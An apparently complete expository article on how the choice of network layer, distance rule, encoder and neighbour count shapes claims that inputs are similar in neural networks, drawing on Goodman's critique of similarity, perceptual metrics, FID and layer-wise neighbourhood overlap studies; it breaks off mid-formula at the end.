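# Choosing a representation space for comparing inputs in neural networks

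## What it means for two inputs to be close in a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word. Along the way, it computes a series of intermediate descriptions of the input, each a list of numbers, or vector. Researchers use these vectors to compare inputs, for example to find the training images that most resemble a test image, to see which sentences a model groups together, or to trace an answer back to the examples behind it. To make such a comparison, they measure distances in a representation space, which is the set of vectors that a chosen map assigns to the inputs. A single network has many of these spaces, and inputs that are close in one can be far apart in another.

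### From an input to a vector

A network consists of layers of units. A unit usually takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, replaces negative results with zero. A unit's output for a given input is its activation, and a layer's activations, in a fixed order, form a vector.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, write this down by cutting the network in two at layer l. Everything up to the cut is the representation map, which takes an input x to its activation vector:

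R_l(x) = f_l(… f₂(f₁(x)) …)

Here f₁ is the function that the first layer computes, f₂ the function of the next layer, and so on. Everything after the cut is the task map T_l, which maps the vector to the output, so the whole network is T_l(R_l(x)) wherever the cut is made. Two inputs with identical activations at some layer must therefore produce identical outputs, however different the inputs are, because the later layers receive only those activations.

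*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes an image classifier whose input is a vector of 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each). Its last hidden layer, just before the output, has 4,096 units. A distance of 5 between two images' pixels is therefore not on the same scale as a distance of 5 between their hidden-layer vectors. We can still compare the order of the distances across spaces, such as which input is nearest and which comes next.

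Some networks produce more than one vector per input at each layer. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token. To get one vector for the whole text, an analyst has to pool these vectors, for example by averaging them or keeping only the last. Image networks often arrange their activations in a grid, which the analyst flattens into one long vector.

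### Four choices behind a similarity claim

Krizhevsky and colleagues give an early and widely copied example of comparing inputs inside a network. For each of five test images, they found the six training images whose vectors in the last hidden layer had the smallest Euclidean (straight-line) distance from its own. The matches were mostly not close to the test image pixel by pixel, but test images of dogs and elephants matched training images of the same animal in a variety of poses.

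That result depends on four choices: a map from inputs to vectors (the last hidden layer), a distance rule (Euclidean), a set of inputs to search (the training images) and a number k of neighbours to look at (six). An input's k nearest neighbours are the k inputs in the search set that are closest to it under the chosen map and distance rule. Changing any of the four choices may change the result, as shown by an example small enough to check by hand.

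Suppose a network receives three inputs, A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 1). In the raw input space, C is at distance 1 from A and B is at distance 3. A layer then maps each input (x₁, x₂) to (0.1 x₁, 5 x₂).

| Input | Raw vector | Distance from A | Vector after the layer | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (3, 0) | 3 | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 5) | 5 |

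B is now nearest to A and C is far off. Nothing about the inputs has changed, and neither ranking is a mistake.

The set of inputs being compared matters just as much. Add a fourth input D = (0.5, 0), which the layer sends to (0.05, 0). D is nearest to A both before and after the layer, so looking only at the single nearest neighbour would suggest that the layer left A's surroundings unchanged. With k = 2 the two spaces disagree again, because A's neighbours are D and C among the raw inputs but D and B after the layer. Without D, k = 2 cannot show a difference, because B and C are the only other inputs and both count as A's neighbours in either space.

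That leaves the distance rule. Three rules account for most of the work in this field. For vectors u and v:

- Euclidean distance is √(Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²), the length of the straight line between them. Smaller means closer.
- The dot product is Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ. Larger means more similar, and long vectors tend to get large values.
- Cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. It depends only on the angle between them: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions.

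Krizhevsky and colleagues used Euclidean distance. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, used cosine to find similar pictures in the vectors of an image encoder. Peterson and colleagues, whose work *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (2019) describes, used the dot product of activations in the second-to-last layer to predict how alike people would rate two images. These rules are not interchangeable. For an input whose vector is P = (2, 0), each of them can pick a different nearest neighbour from the same three candidates:

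| Candidate | Euclidean distance from P | Cosine with P | Dot product with P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q = (2, 1) | **1.00** | 0.89 | 4 |
| R = (5, 0) | 3.00 | **1.00** | 10 |
| S = (8, 6) | 8.49 | 0.80 | **16** |

The dot product of P with itself is only 4, so under that rule P is less similar to itself than to R or S. The three rules produce the same ranking if all vectors have the same length. The location of the origin also matters. In the earlier example, the cosine between A and any other vector is undefined because A has length zero. Adding 1 to every coordinate makes it defined without changing any Euclidean distance.

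### Goodman's argument, and what a space adds to it

Similarity depends on such choices outside neural networks too. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar makes no definite claim until we say in what respect they are similar.

Goodman's central argument is that any two things share the same number of properties, so counting shared properties cannot make one pair more alike than another. Comparing counts is needed because everything would be similar to everything if one shared property were enough, and no two things would be similar if they had to share all their properties. Goodman identifies a property with the class of things that have it. In a world of n things, a class that contains both members of a given pair may include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes. For example, if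 A, B and C were the only things, A and B would share two properties, membership of {A, B} and of {A, B, C}, and A and C would also share two.

Breaking the tie by replacing these classes with a shorter list of recognisable properties requires someone to decide which properties are important, and Goodman argues that importance changes with the purpose of the comparison. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the owner cares about destination, so which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when. Even for pitch, which seems to have only one dimension, it is an open question whether middle C is more like the D beside it or the C an octave up.

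Goodman compared similarity to motion, which also needs a frame of reference, but he thought similarity had a further problem. Specifying the frame makes "it moves" a complete statement, whereas specifying the shared property makes "they are similar" redundant, since one has already said what the two things share. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) quotes his description of "is similar to" as "little more than a blank to be filled".

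Medin and colleagues, all psychologists, took the criticism seriously but kept the concept. They argue that similarity can vary with context and still be lawful, provided one can find out what determines the respects in which things are compared. They cite an experiment in which people judged a snake and a raccoon far more alike after the experimenter mentioned pets. They also cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's remark that an earlier process extracts the features people compare. In a network, that earlier process is the stack of layers up to the point of comparison, and it can be inspected.

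A representation space fills Goodman's blank with its coordinates, which are the respects in which inputs are compared. The scale of each coordinate sets its weight. In the example with A, B and C, the squared distance between two raw inputs is the squared difference in x₁ plus the squared difference in x₂, with equal weight on both. After the layer, it is 0.01 times the squared difference in x₁ plus 25 times the squared difference in x₂. The second coordinate now counts 2,500 times as much as the first, which is the only reason A's nearest neighbour changes. With ReLU units, the weights depend on which inputs are compared, because a unit that outputs zero for both inputs adds nothing to their distance but may add a great deal to the distance between another pair.

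Human judgements of text similarity also depend on weights, but the weights are unstated. Deshpande and colleagues model a person's rating of two sentences as Σᵢ wᵢ simᵢ(s₁, s₂), where simᵢ is the similarity in one aspect and the rater's weights wᵢ add up to 1. One of their pairs describes a windsurfer skimming the water and a surfer riding a wave. On a scale from 1 to 5, the pair scores 5 for "the base of the object", since both stand on a board, and 1 for "the way the object is propelled". A rater who weights the two aspects equally would give the pair 3 overall, and one who puts nine tenths of the weight on the board would give it 4.6. SimCSE, a model that produces vectors for sentences, did much worse when the researchers specified which aspect to compare. Its rank correlation with human ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement, was 88 on a standard benchmark of overall similarity and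 47.5 on theirs. SimCSE evidently matched the usual weighting of aspects but had little ability to judge them separately.

OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into vectors, did better than earlier systems at search and classification but worse on sentence similarity. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022) cites Goodman, asks whether "Jack loves Jill" and "Mary loves chocolates" are similar, and suggests that the models may not suit the particular definition of similarity used in the benchmarks. That explanation favors OpenAI's own models, but whether the two sentences are similar does depend on the respect in which they are compared.

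A representation space determines the respects in which inputs are compared, but it doesn't identify them. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) reports critics' objection that vector accounts of meaning turn the problem of specifying these respects into the problem of choosing dimensions. The dimensions of vectors learned by a neural network usually have no readable interpretation, so one can know exactly how far apart two inputs are at layer 12 without knowing in what respect they differ.

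A group of inputs that are all close to one another in a layer may have no property common to all of them, so labelling the group calls for caution. Goodman's example of three discs shows how this can happen. One is half red and half blue, one is half blue and half yellow, and one is half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three.

### Closeness, arrangement and information

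Much confusion comes from treating three questions as one: which inputs are close in one space, whether two spaces arrange inputs similarly, and what information a space contains.

Closeness is measured from a particular input in one space, and the result is a ranked list of that input's neighbours. In the example, B is A's closest neighbour after the layer.

Comparing how two spaces arrange inputs requires the same inputs in both. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) represent each space as a table of numbers, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. A representational similarity measure turns the two tables into one score. A widely used measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all pairwise dot products. Two spaces can have the same arrangement but different coordinates. For example, a layer that outputs (−x₂,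 x₁) rotates every vector by 90 degrees, which changes the coordinates but preserves every distance and angle. A simple score is neighbourhood overlap, the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours in one space that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other. For A, B and C with k = 1, the stretching layer changes only A's nearest neighbour, so the overlap is two thirds.

The information in a vector is whatever one could work out from it, whether or not it affects distances. The stretching layer reversed which of A's neighbours was closer but lost no information, since multiplying the first output by 10 and dividing the second by 5 recovers the original input. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether some property can be read from them, could still separate B from A easily, even though they are now only 0.3 apart. Some measures of arrangement are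 unaffected by any reversible linear transformation, and Klabunde and colleagues point out that these cannot distinguish such a pair of spaces. Such a measure would therefore score the raw and stretched inputs as equivalent, although A has a different nearest neighbour in each.

Other layers do destroy information. Suppose a layer has a single ReLU unit that outputs x₂ − x₁ when this is positive and zero otherwise. C gets 1, while A and B both get 0, so neither a probe nor any later layer can separate A from B. In *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, Li, Zhang and Malik traced near-collisions of this kind in real networks to the ReLU function. Very different inputs could have almost the same activations and hence the same classification. A distance of zero therefore shows that the layer has lost the information distinguishing that pair of inputs, but a small distance is not enough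 to show this.

### The candidate spaces

All three questions can be put to any of the following spaces.

| Space | The vector for an input | What makes two inputs close |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Pixel values, or counts of the words in a text | Matching pixels or shared words |
| External embedding | The output of a different model from the one under study | Whatever that other model's training brought together |
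| Activations of a layer | The outputs of the layer's units, pooled over tokens for a text | Similar outputs, above all on the units that vary most |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Strengths of a few features from a large dictionary, which a small added network uses to rewrite the activations | The same features present at similar strength |
| Gradients | The change that training on the input would cause in each parameter | Similar changes to the parameters |

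Raw inputs and external embeddings are the easiest to use because they require no access to the network's activations or parameters. For the same reason, distances in them would be the same if the network under study had never been trained.

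## Similarity measured on raw inputs or with another model

### Matching pixels and shared words

Pixel distance compares each pixel in one image with the pixel at the same position in the other, so two images are close only if the same things appear in the same places. For example, suppose a row of six pixels is dark except for one bright spot, (0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0). Moving the spot one place to the right gives (0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0), which is at a Euclidean distance of √200 ≈ 14.1 from the original. A completely dark row is at distance 10, so removing the spot counts as a smaller change than moving it one place. Moving the spot three places also gives a distance of 14.1, because the distance stops growing once the two spots no longer overlap.

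*Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder* (2023) shows photographs with the same problem, where a slightly altered copy is farther from the original than a picture of something else. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) tests how often small shifts change which of two distorted versions of an image is closer to the original by pixel distance. Shifting the distorted versions sideways by one pixel reversed the result in about 12% of cases. Shifting them by three pixels, about 1% of the width of a 256-pixel image, reversed it in 29%.

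For text, the counterpart of matching pixels is counting shared words. Three formulas are standard:

- Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either.
- TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) turns a text into a vector with one entry per word. The entry is the word's count in the text times log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore weigh more. Cosine is the usual distance rule.
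- BM25, a formula from search engines, scores a text against a query. Each query word adds its rarity weight times f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL)), where f is the word's count in the text and L is the text's length relative to the average. The constants, often k = 1.2 and b = 0.75, reduce the value of repetition and penalise long texts.

All three have trouble with negation. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" share six of their seven distinct words, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.86. "Kids can take this medicine without harm" means roughly the same as the first sentence but shares no words with it, so it scores 0.

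Weighting words by rarity makes the problem worse. The cosine between the first two sentences is 0.93 on plain word counts. Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 texts, "the", "is" and "for" appear in every text, "not" in 500, "safe" and "children" in 50 each, and "drug" in 10. "Not" then has a weight of 0.69, compared with 4.6 for "drug", and the cosine rises to 0.99. With BM25 and the first sentence as the query, "not" adds nothing to the score because it isn't in the query. If texts average six words, the negated sentence scores about 6% below an exact copy, and only because it is longer. This isn't a problem for someone looking for texts about drug safety in children, since both sentences are relevant.

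### What raw distances are good for

None of these formulas contains a parameter of the network, so pixel distance and word overlap are the same for a trained network and an untrained one and cannot show what the network does. (The model randomisation test, which checks whether a similarity score changes when random numbers replace the network's parameters, would catch this at once.)

Raw-input distances are well suited to finding near-duplicates, where the goal is to match pixels or words. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) searched for copied training images among the output of 41 image generators, with 100,000 images from each. They used a pixel distance calibrated for how close a generated image is to its other near neighbours in the training set, because a plain image is close to many others. Most generators trained on CIFAR10,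 a set of very small images, produced exact copies. On three datasets of larger images, they found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying, although some generated images reproduced the content of a training image without matching its pixels.

Stein and colleagues also tried three automatic memorisation scores computed on another network's features, and found none of them reliable. Two of the scores changed little when the training images were replaced with test images, which the generators could not have copied. They recommended the pixel search instead, even though it needs manual work and tuning. For text, Jaccard similarity between sets of short word sequences can find copies in the same way.

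The other proper use is as a baseline. If images of the same class are already neighbours in pixel space, finding them close together in a layer doesn't show that the network brought them together. The same confounder affects measures that compare whole representation spaces.

The baseline sometimes performs better than a comparison based on the network's own activity. Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, represented each input by a graph of the network's activity. Every connection between two units is an edge, weighted by the size of the first unit's activation times the connection's parameter. They added edges from the heaviest to the lightest and recorded how long each connected piece lasted before merging into a larger one. Two inputs are close if their graphs have the same edges in long-lasting pieces.

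On MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, similarity between graphs largely followed similarity between the raw images, but classes were less cohesive in the graph space than in the input space. One would expect a classifier to make classes more cohesive. Gebhart and colleagues suggest that the cause is "a subtle kind of overfitting", in which representations are too specific to particular regions of the input space.

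The evidence for that explanation is weak. The result comes from heatmaps of small networks, with no numerical measure of cohesion. Testing the explanation would require the same heatmaps for an untrained network. The graph also covers every layer, starting with the input pixels, so it could look disordered even if the last hidden layer separated the classes cleanly. The graph distance still carried class information, since a simple classifier that used it reached 80% to 89% accuracy on the two greyscale datasets. The finding does show that a space built from activations does not always group classes better than pixels do.

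### Deep features and human judgement

Another network's activations are usually better than pixel distances at predicting how similar two images look to people. The best-known test is by Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They showed people a reference patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the reference. The distortions included noise, shifts, blur (which is obvious to the eye but changes pixel distance little) and the output of real programs for tasks such as sharpening and colouring. This test produced 484,000 judgements. In a second, smaller test, people judged whether two patches were the same. The researchers used small patches to keep people from judging by subject matter, citing Medin and colleagues.

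Their measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), sends both patches through a network and compares activations at several layers:

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1/P_l) Σ_p ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ_lp − ŷ⁰_lp)‖²

Here ŷ_lp is the vector of activations at position p of layer l for patch x, scaled to length 1, and ŷ⁰_lp is the same for patch x₀. P_l is the number of positions in the layer, and w_l holds the weights that multiply the difference in each coordinate. If all the weights are 1, the squared distance between the two vectors at each position equals 2(1 − cosine), so the measure is twice the cosine distance, averaged over positions and summed over layers. Fitting the weights to human judgements gives the calibrated version.

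A measure's score on each comparison was the fraction of people who made the same choice. If four out of five people chose one version, choosing it scored 0.8, while a randomly chosen person would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on average. People scored 73.9% overall. Pixel distance scored 63.2%, and two hand-designed measures of image structure, SSIM and FSIM, scored about the same. Uncalibrated features from three image classifiers scored between 67.0% and 68.9%, which is between a third and just over half of the way from pixel distance's score to a typical person's.

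Networks with random parameters barely improved on the pixel measures, but networks trained without labels did about as well as classifiers. Training therefore accounts for most of the gain, though it did not have to use human judgements. Retraining the whole network on those judgements improved its scores on the artificial distortions but lowered them on the output of real programs.

Deep features are also less sensitive to shifts. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) reports that moving the reference patches by two pixels reduced multi-scale SSIM's agreement with people by more than 7 percentage points, but barely reduced that of deep measures. On the same-or-different test, however, LPIPS's score fell by between 3 and 7 points.

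Features that are better for classification are not always better models of human perception, although Zhang and colleagues concluded that they are. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites evidence that classification performance and agreement with human perception can be negatively correlated, and questions whether a perceptual measure needs deep features. LPIPS is still widely used, but *CLPIPS* (2026) reports that existing measures agree only moderately with people's rankings when the task is to regenerate an image from a prompt.

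### Changing the encoder changes the ranking

Researchers also use external embeddings to judge image generators, by comparing a whole collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. An encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector, provides the space. The usual distance rule is the Fréchet distance, which summarises each collection by its mean μ and covariance Σ:

FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

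The subscripts stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. When the encoder is Inception-v3, a classifier trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, the result is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which was the standard score in the field for years.

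Stein and colleagues compared such scores with human judgement for their 41 generators. More than 1,000 participants judged whether individual images were real or generated, giving 207,000 responses in total. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and did about as well as the others on faces. Yet FID often ranked them below GANs, an older type of generator trained against a second network that classifies images as real or fake. When Stein and colleagues kept the Fréchet formula but replaced Inception with DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels on a large and varied set of images, the bias toward GANs disappeared and the ranking came much closer to the human one.

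The Fréchet distance rewards variety as well as realism, whereas participants judged only realism, but Stein and colleagues found that variety did not explain the mismatch. One GAN, for example, had a better FID than most diffusion models even though its images were less varied. Heatmaps suggested that Inception itself was the cause. On photographs of faces, the regions that most affected its score were typically not part of the face, which is plausible for a network trained to sort images into ImageNet's classes.

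More recent work has made it hard to treat DINOv2 as the settled choice. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) took one generator and tuned separate copies of it to minimise the Fréchet distance in different spaces. The table gives the distance between each copy's images and the training images, divided by the same distance for held-out real photographs. A score of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training images as the held-out photographs are, and lower is better. MAE is an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images, and SigLIP is one trained to match images with text.

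| Generator | Inception | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.98 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 |
| Tuned in Inception space | **0.48** | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 |
| Tuned in DINOv2 space | 2.91 | **2.11** | 10.88 | 16.92 |
| Tuned in MAE space | 3.83 | 5.30 | **1.11** | 14.44 |
| Tuned in SigLIP space | 4.60 | 4.27 | 9.09 | **3.61** |

Each copy scores best in the space it was tuned for, but Inception and SigLIP rank the four tuned copies in opposite orders. A score below 1 does not mean that the images look real. The best generator in the human comparison by Yang and colleagues had an FID of 0.77, against 1.68 for real photographs, yet people still preferred the photographs.

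Yang and colleagues therefore average the ratios over six encoders, as does *FeaTok* (2026). *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) uses 14, arguing that one encoder can put two different collections at distance zero, while a sufficiently diverse set of encoders would detect any difference. This is a good argument for catching fakes, but it doesn't settle how much each difference should matter, because the choice of encoders still sets the weights. The scores also depend on the configuration used within one family of encoders. *GPIC* (2026) tried eight configurations of DINOv2 on five generators and found strong but imperfect agreement on how the generators ranked (0.795 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement).

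Any encoder trained for recognition may also be inadequate, because, as *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out, such training teaches a network to ignore changes in texture and sharpness, which people notice. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (October 2026) found that agreement with human judgement still depends strongly on the encoder.

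### Whether an embedding can show true similarity

How similar people judge two inputs to be depends on the respect in which they compare them, so there is no single human judgement of similarity for an embedding to match. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million judgements of which of three images was the odd one out in a particular respect, such as colour, pose or lighting. Two people agreed 67.5% of the time on average, where guessing would give 33.3%. LPIPS matched people's choices 46.2% of the time, and DreamSim, a newer measure tuned on human judgements, 50.5%. Both give a pair of images the same score whatever the respect, so they could not have done well across all of them.

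Wang and colleagues trained a model that takes the respect in which to compare images as a text prompt, and it came within 2.8 points of the human figure. In a search of 1.7 million photographs, it returned different nearest neighbours for the same image depending on the prompt. Part of that difference arose because the ranking subtracted 0.3 times the overall similarity to make the results more varied. The model did not fully isolate some respects. When prompted with the number of objects, it still rated a pair of ducks as closer to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things.

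Text embeddings have weaknesses too, including negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives a simple example that most general-purpose embeddings get wrong. The likely cause, according to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), is that these models learn words from their context, and opposites tend to occur in similar contexts. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that in two models that embed text and audio together, a negated description was at least as close to its affirmative counterpart as to a paraphrase of itself. In one of the models, negating a sound changed the vector only about an eighth as much as naming a different sound. The drug sentences might therefore be close together in a text embedding space, as they are under TF-IDF.

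An external embedding reflects which inputs another model learned to represent as similar. It can help show which topics a training set covers or whether it contains paraphrases of the test questions, provided someone has checked the embedding against the relevant kind of similarity. But like pixel distance, it doesn't show which inputs the network under study represents as similar. For example, an embedding model may place the two drug sentences close together even though a medical chatbot gives opposite answers to them, or far apart even though the chatbot confuses them. To find out whether the chatbot distinguishes them, we have to look at its own activations or answers.

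## How an input's neighbours change from layer to layer

Comparing inputs by their activations requires choosing a layer. How much the choice matters depends on where in the network an input's neighbours change and how quickly.

### Neighbourhood overlap

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, measured the change with neighbourhood overlap, the average share of neighbours that two layers have in common. For N inputs and two layers l and m, the formula is

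χ(l, m) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ A_l(i, j) · A_m(i, j)

where A_l(i, j) is 1 if input j is among the k nearest neighbours of input i in layer l, and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only when j is a neighbour of i in both layers, so the inner sum counts shared neighbours.

The same formula can compare a layer with the class labels. Replacing A_m(i, j) with 1 whenever i and j belong to the same class gives the label overlap, the average share of an input's neighbours that belong to its own class.

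Suppose a classifier receives three photographs of cats and three of trucks. The table lists each photograph's nearest neighbour (k = 1) in three layers.

| Photograph | Early layer | Late layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | Truck 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 |
| Cat 2 | Truck 1 | Cat 1 | Cat 3 |
| Cat 3 | Truck 3 | Cat 2 | Cat 1 |
| Truck 1 | Cat 1 | Truck 2 | Truck 2 |
| Truck 2 | Truck 3 | Truck 1 | Truck 1 |
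| Truck 3 | Truck 2 | Truck 2 | Truck 2 |
| **Label overlap** | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| **Overlap with output** | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1 |

The late layer and the output layer both have perfect label overlap, but only the trucks have the same nearest neighbour in both. A cat's neighbours can all be cats in both layers but be different cats in each.

Both scores should be compared with chance. Random neighbours would give an overlap between layers of k/(N − 1), which is 0.2 here, and a label overlap of 0.4, because two of the five other photographs belong to the same class. The early layer is slightly below chance on both scores.

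Doimo and colleagues used Euclidean distance to compare layers of the same network. The formula also works for comparing two different networks, as in *To Align or Not To Align* (2026).

### A late change in an image classifier

Doimo and colleagues applied the measure to ResNet152, a 152-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet. They took 300 training images from each of 300 classes, 90,000 in all, and set k to 30. With these settings, the value expected by chance is about 0.0003 for the overlap between layers and 0.003 for the label overlap.

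The overlap with the output layer stays close to zero for the first 142 layers. It reaches 0.35 at layer 151 and 0.73 at layer 152, the last before the output. Of the 30 neighbours an image has at the output, about 10 are also its neighbours at layer 151 and about 22 at layer 152. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, gives the same two overlap values.

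The label overlap rises slightly earlier. It is 0.10 at layer 142, about 30 times chance, then roughly 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 at layers 145, 148 and 151, and 0.83 at the output. At layer 151, about 70% of an image's neighbours share its class on average, but only 35% are also its neighbours at the output, as with the cats in the example. Some images at this layer have almost only neighbours of their own class and others have almost none, a split that is not visible in the averages.

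An input's neighbours change slowly before layer 142. Consecutive layers share about 95% of them, and replacing half takes 20 to 30 layers in the middle of the network. At layer 142, 45% of them change in a single step.

The jump from 0.35 to 0.73 has a different cause, because the network applies no learned parameters between layers 151 and 152. Layer 151 outputs 2,048 numbers at each position of a 7-by-7 grid, or 100,352 numbers. Layer 152 averages each of the 2,048 over the 49 positions. The two values therefore come from the same activations, flattened into a vector at layer 151 and averaged over the grid at layer 152. Flattened vectors are close only if the same features appear in the same places, a weakness they share with pixel distance. Averaging discards position, which probably explains why the neighbours at layer 152 are so much more similar to those at the output.

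Doimo and colleagues put the overlap between layers 151 and 152 at 0.61, but the thesis puts it at 0.31. The lower value fits the other results more easily. If the overlap were 0.61, layer 151's own overlap with the output would be higher than 0.35, unless almost every neighbour that drops out between layer 152 and the output was one that layers 151 and 152 shared.

### What the earlier layers group together

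Earlier layers can have structure even when their overlap with the output is low. Doimo and colleagues looked for dense groups of images separated by emptier regions. In pixel space, the images formed two main groups, roughly light and dark, which had disappeared by layer 34. By layer 97 there were two new groups, one richer in animals and the other in man-made objects, and at layer 142 these still held 97% of the images. They then split into smaller groups, such as kinds of dog, spiders and four-wheeled vehicles at layer 145, and into roughly one group per class by layer 152.

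The early division into animals and objects matched the true division only weakly, with agreement reaching 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

In layer 34, a few images are neighbours of a large part of the dataset. The ten most frequent appeared in almost half of the 90,000 neighbourhoods, and one was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 images. Most of them were simple pictures, such as a dot or blob on a plain background. A search for similar images in this layer would return many of the same pictures whatever the query.

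Class information builds up before an image's neighbours reflect it. When Doimo trained linear classifiers on successive layers, their accuracy rose steadily through the network. The neighbours change abruptly at the end, but by then much of the information needed to tell the classes apart is already present.

The thesis reports that label overlap rose near the output in ten convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small filters at every position in an image), and that the rise was later and more abrupt in the deeper ones. The change was more gradual in a Vision Transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Its label overlap was already about 0.4 halfway through the network and reached 0.75 by the end.

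The change in label overlap also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the overlap is 0.78 for raw pixels and reaches 1 by layer 34 of a ResNet152 trained on the digits. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it rises gradually from around layer 34. The late, sudden change is therefore typical of deep convolutional classifiers with many classes, and we shouldn't expect it in every network.

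### What this means for choosing a layer

The distance between two layers is a poor guide to how similar they are. Layer 142 of ResNet152 is more than nine tenths of the way through the network, yet an input has almost none of the same neighbours there as at the output. By contrast, two layers 20 apart in the middle of the network may share half of their neighbours. A claim about "a late layer" could refer to layer 142, 151 or 152, which would give three very different lists of similar images.

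"The last layer" could mean the grid at layer 151, its average at layer 152 or the output scores. The output layer only takes weighted sums of the 2,048 numbers from layer 152 and adds constants, but this replaces about a quarter of the neighbours.

An analyst should therefore state the layer and how they reduced it to one vector, and should calculate how much the neighbours overlap between the plausible candidates on their own data. The choice hardly matters if the overlap is high, but if it is low, a finding from one layer holds only for that layer until someone repeats it in the others. Counting how often each input appears as a neighbour takes little extra work and would reveal the problem found at layer 34.

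### Networks trained without class labels

The last layers of a classifier group images by class because training rewards the network for separating classes at the output. Training for other tasks gives no such reward. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied two families of transformers, which are networks that process a sequence of tokens through a stack of identical blocks. Image GPT (iGPT) learned to predict the next pixel of an image, and ESM-2 learned to fill in missing amino acids in a protein. The researchers averaged over the tokens to get one vector per input.

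The iGPT analysis used 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 classes and k = 30, as in the ResNet152 study. The label overlap peaked about 40% of the way through the network, at 0.15 in the smallest model, 0.27 in the medium one and 0.35 in the largest. Doimo reports that it dropped to about zero by the end of the largest model. The peak of 0.35 is close to the 0.37 that the thesis reports at the output of the classifier AlexNet, even though iGPT was trained without class labels.

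Valeriani and colleagues measured the share of a protein's neighbours that were its remote relatives, meaning proteins with a common ancestor and a similar structure but very different amino acid sequences. They used 10,256 proteins and k = 10, and left out close relatives. The share rose to about 0.8 and stayed there through the middle of the network, then fell to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. Earlier work had searched for related proteins in the last hidden layer. In another protein model, ProtT5, searching a middle layer instead improved accuracy by about 6% with no further training.

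When a network is trained to reproduce pixels or amino acids, its last layers have to recover details of the input, and neighbours there no longer reflect broad categories. This is the opposite of what one might expect from ResNet152. Language models also learn by predicting tokens, so their last layer may not be the one that groups texts best by meaning.

Averaged tokens call for some caution, because averaging changed the neighbours so much in ResNet152. Valeriani and colleagues checked how averaging affected estimates of dimension in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, but not how it affected the neighbours.

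### Intrinsic dimension as a guide

Finding the best layer by label overlap requires labels. Valeriani and colleagues proposed a way to find it without labels, using the data's intrinsic dimension. This is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. For example, points along a curved wire in a room have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although each has three coordinates.

They estimated it with a method called TwoNN, which uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its first and second nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly at that scale in d dimensions, the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds a number x with probability x⁻ᵈ. The value of d that best fits N observed ratios is

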